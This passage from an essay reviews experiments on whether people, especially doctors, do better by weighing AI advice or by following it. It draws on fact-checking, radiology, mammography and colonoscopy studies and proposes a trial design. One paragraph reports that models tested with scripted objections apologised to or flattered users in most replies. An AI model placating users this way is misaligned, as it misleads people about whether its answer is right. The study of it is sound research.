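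This gap doesn't show that weighing failed. Some physicians never used the chat, and those who did sent fewer than two messages per case on average. A plan could lack a good idea because the physician had considered and rejected it, or because she had never asked the AI. In the chat logs, however, the AI made many good suggestions that physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI as they had used it, if they had added all of its suggestions to their plans.

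A physician who adds every AI suggestion to their own plan is following the AI in a sense, but also keeps their own ideas. This works for treatment plans because a plan can include many actions, and because most of the severe errors that AI systems made on these cases were omissions. It doesn't work when the options exclude each other, such as a choice between the usual dose and half of it.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians made diagnoses. The clinician and an AI system each gave an opinion, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 75 percent with traditional resources. With the AI, they averaged 82 percent when they gave their opinion first and 85 percent when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but chance could explain its lead over the assisted clinicians, so the trial gives Raz only weak support.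 The trial also found no significant harm from showing clinicians the AI's opinion first, although this might have influenced their thinking.

Doctors' opinions can be worth having even when the AI is good. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different mistakes. Someone who only follows the AI loses the information in the doctors' opinions. However, the researchers pooled the diagnoses themselves, so no doctor had to weigh the AI's advice, whereas Raz's claim is about what happens when people do the weighing.

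### Following the AI only when it is confident

The closest thing to a test of that claim is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each participant judged 30 statements and saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely each one was to be true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated 70 percent likely were true. Participants could look things up online and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

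Participants got 73.5 percent of the statements right. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have got 73.3 percent right, so on average they lost nothing by weighing its advice. But whether weighing helped depended on the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants would have done better by copying the AI. When it was 50 percent, they got 62 percent right, while copying would have been no better than chance.

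This supports Raz more than one would expect from the average. His argument concerns a better judge, and an AI that rates a statement at 50 percent is not a better judge of it than someone who can look it up. A sensible person would therefore follow only the AI's confident estimates. The researchers tested a version of this policy on new participants, and the table compares it with the alternatives.

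| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the estimate every time | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical model combining people's answers with the AI's estimates as well as possible would get 75.3 percent right. So on this task, almost perfect weighing would hardly improve on a simple rule about when to follow the AI.

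The experiment separates weighing from following only by calculation. The researchers applied the AI's answer themselves in the confident cases, so nobody had to decide to follow it or resist the urge to overrule it.

Participants fell short mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight. A doctor who overrates her own accuracy makes the same mistake, and learning more about the AI's accuracy wouldn't correct it.

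The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would hardly beat the AI alone. We would expect this where people have little information that the AI lacks. We can infer less from it about cases where people do have such information, such as a doctor whose patient has just mentioned an allergy.

### What earlier studies found

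Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, people using it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better, using the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems, so the loss is what Raz would predict. The gain favours adding advice to one's other evidence, since people benefited from an AI that performed worse than they did.

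One group of researchers used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which would mean that the people with the most to gain from following the AI are also the worst at noticing when they should.

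Early trials with chatbots fit the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Their median score was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment cases by 6.5 points.

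*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found that no approach was associated with higher scores, whether doctors pasted in the whole case or typed short queries. Chatbots therefore probably do worse when doctors use them because of what doctors ask for or what they do with the answers, rather than because doctors tell them less about the patient. The 2025 and 2026 trials used stronger models and still found that assisted doctors did no better than the best AI alone.

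### Counting the X-ray twice

An experiment with radiologists, first reported in 2023, shows how weighing AI advice can go wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of how likely an abnormality was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured the radiologists' accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

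The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy when they indicated with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and reduced it when they were uncertain. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would never expect to do worse with more of it.

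Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers show mathematically that underweighting the estimate can't by itself make the AI's advice harmful, but treating it as independent can. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI also flags a possible abnormality may become much too confident because she has counted the shadow twice.

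This is the double counting that Raz warned about, though here it distorts a belief. The radiologists' own readings were still useful. An ideal combination of their readings and the AI's estimates would have been more accurate than either, scoring 0.88 against the AI's 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The radiologists also became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have. But most of them were bad at combining what they knew with the AI's estimates. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

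The fact-checking experiment supports the same division of labour but gives a different reason for the lack of response to AI. People in the radiology experiment trusted the AI's information too little, whereas the fact-checkers trusted their own too much. A hospital would need to know which error its doctors make, because showing them the system's record could correct distrust, but doctors who overrate themselves would need to see their own record.

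### A score that assigns readers and advises them

A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women used AI advice in two ways. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the places the AI had marked as suspicious.

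Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent with the usual two radiologists, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

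The score worked much like an indicator-rule when it was used to assign readers, because the programme had decided in advance what each score would mean and staff didn't reconsider it for each woman. Radiologists also saw the score on the screen, as evidence to weigh. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary screening, so it can't show how much each use of the score contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone.

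To separate the two uses, researchers would need a group in which they used the score to assign readers but didn't show it to them. The fact-checking experiment had such a group. After the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mammography may well be different, because a mark on an image can draw a radiologist's attention to something she would have missed.

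### Whether people can tell how much an answer is worth

Anyone who weighs an answer needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do when the AI's answer is almost always wrong. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model got wrong.

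In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less and got 17 percent right with it, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was just as strong.

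Raz's claim doesn't apply here, because the AI was a worse judge than the participants. The experiments show people failing at an earlier step, recognising whether the AI is a better judge than they are. The fact-checkers did this well, but the researchers had told them that the AI's estimates were calibrated and showed them the correct answer after every statement. Most people who ask a chatbot about a film or a rash get neither kind of help.

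In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper from November 2026, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues doubt that the reasoning a model displays gives people grounds for relying on its advice. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a model look like something that thinks, and so like something one could defer to, but that people defer only if they also believe the model knows better than they do. They mention a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They compare this response to pre-emption, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons.

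*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in April 2026, reports an experiment that points the other way, though less clearly than it first seems. In it, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought no significant improvement.

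Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for those who saw the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases instead of 75. The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong.

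Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did worst on this measure, agreeing with a wrong first suggestion at least 63 percent of the time. The list seems to have made them more likely to accept the top diagnosis, even though it gave them alternatives to weigh. One experiment with an old model can't establish that displaying reasoning is harmless, but it also gives no reason to hide the reasoning.

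A user might instead test an answer by disputing it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues examined how 14 models responded to scripted objections such as "That's completely false", collecting 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, although they apologised to the user, praised him or otherwise took his side in 85 percent. Even when they apologised outright, they usually kept the claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent.

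A polite reply is therefore a poor sign that the user was right. A model's persistence is a good sign that its answer is right only if it gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Alnasser and colleagues classified replies by what happened to the claim, whose authority the reply relied on, its tone and its support, but none of these categories shows whether the original answer was correct. A doctor who objects to the advice "halve the dose" learns little from the reply if the system almost never changes its answer, or if it does so whenever someone objects. She would learn more by giving it the fact she thinks it missed.

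In 57 percent of replies to objections about health advice, the models referred the user to a doctor or some other outside authority. This is sensible for a patient, but it doesn't help a doctor resolve her objection.

### Whether reliance weakens the judgment that weighing needs

A person who always follows a system may lose the ability to judge when not to follow it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

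Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. Because the researchers compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random, something else may have caused the fall, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may simply have become less attentive when working without highlighting, in which case they might recover quickly.

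If the AI did cause the fall, that would count against Lange's expectation that people keep their skills if they treat outputs as added evidence and stay alert for exceptions. The doctors made every decision themselves, watched the screen throughout, and could ignore any spot the AI highlighted. Weighing outputs would then not be enough to preserve the skill of finding adenomas without AI.

The fact-checking experiment shows how the process might begin. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. This reduced the quality of their own information only slightly, and saving effort on easy cases is reasonable. But a doctor who does this for years misses practice, mostly on cases where the answer is clear.

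How much this matters depends on which cases people still decide. The fact-checkers were worth consulting because they got 62 percent right when the AI was at 50 percent. If long reliance had reduced them to guessing, sending them the uncertain statements would have gained nothing. Following confident outputs could therefore weaken the skill people need when the AI is uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that it does, since that would require tracking the same people for months and testing them without AI.

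### A direct test

Some existing designs come close to what a direct test needs, but neither of the two described here includes an instruction to follow the AI. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians wrote a plan, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the plan or keep it. This shows whether each change helped or did harm. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) adds a useful measure, a count of how often doctors chose treatments that the AI had mentioned and how often they chose similar ones that it hadn't.

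A direct test could use old dosing cases in which specialists have since agreed on the right dose. The system should be clearly better than the doctors at reading the records, and the researchers should tell every doctor how accurate both she and the system were on a set of practice cases. In a quarter of the cases, the doctor would also get a relevant fact that the system lacks, such as an allergy. The researchers would then assign doctors at random to four groups:

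- The first group decides without seeing the system's output.
- The second sees the output and weighs it however they think best.
- The third prescribes whatever the output recommends, without working out the dose.
- The fourth does the same unless an exception on a short list applies, such as an allergy missing from the records.

The group that always follows the system should consist of real doctors, even though anyone can calculate how well the system does alone. Raz's normal justification thesis concerns people who try to follow an authority, and they sometimes fail. Some doctors would be unable to resist correcting an output that looked wrong. The researchers should therefore count every doctor in the group they assigned her to, whether or not she followed her instructions.

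If Raz is right, the doctors who always follow the advice should do better than those who weigh it, provided everyone has the same records. Lackey and Jäger would expect the doctors who weigh the advice to do better when they know about the allergy. Regan's indicator-rules and Lange's conditions both suggest that following the advice except in listed cases would work best overall. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 73 percent, each group would need to make about 3,500 decisions, and more in practice because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

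The researchers should also ask the doctors how confident they are in each dose. Weighing the advice could improve the doctors' confidence, and so their decisions about further tests, without changing what they prescribe.

The doctors would then keep to their assigned methods for six months and afterwards work out a new set of doses without AI. If those who always followed the AI's advice had become worse at this than those who weighed it, a hospital would have to decide how many additional correct doses now would justify a decline in its doctors' ability to catch wrong ones later.
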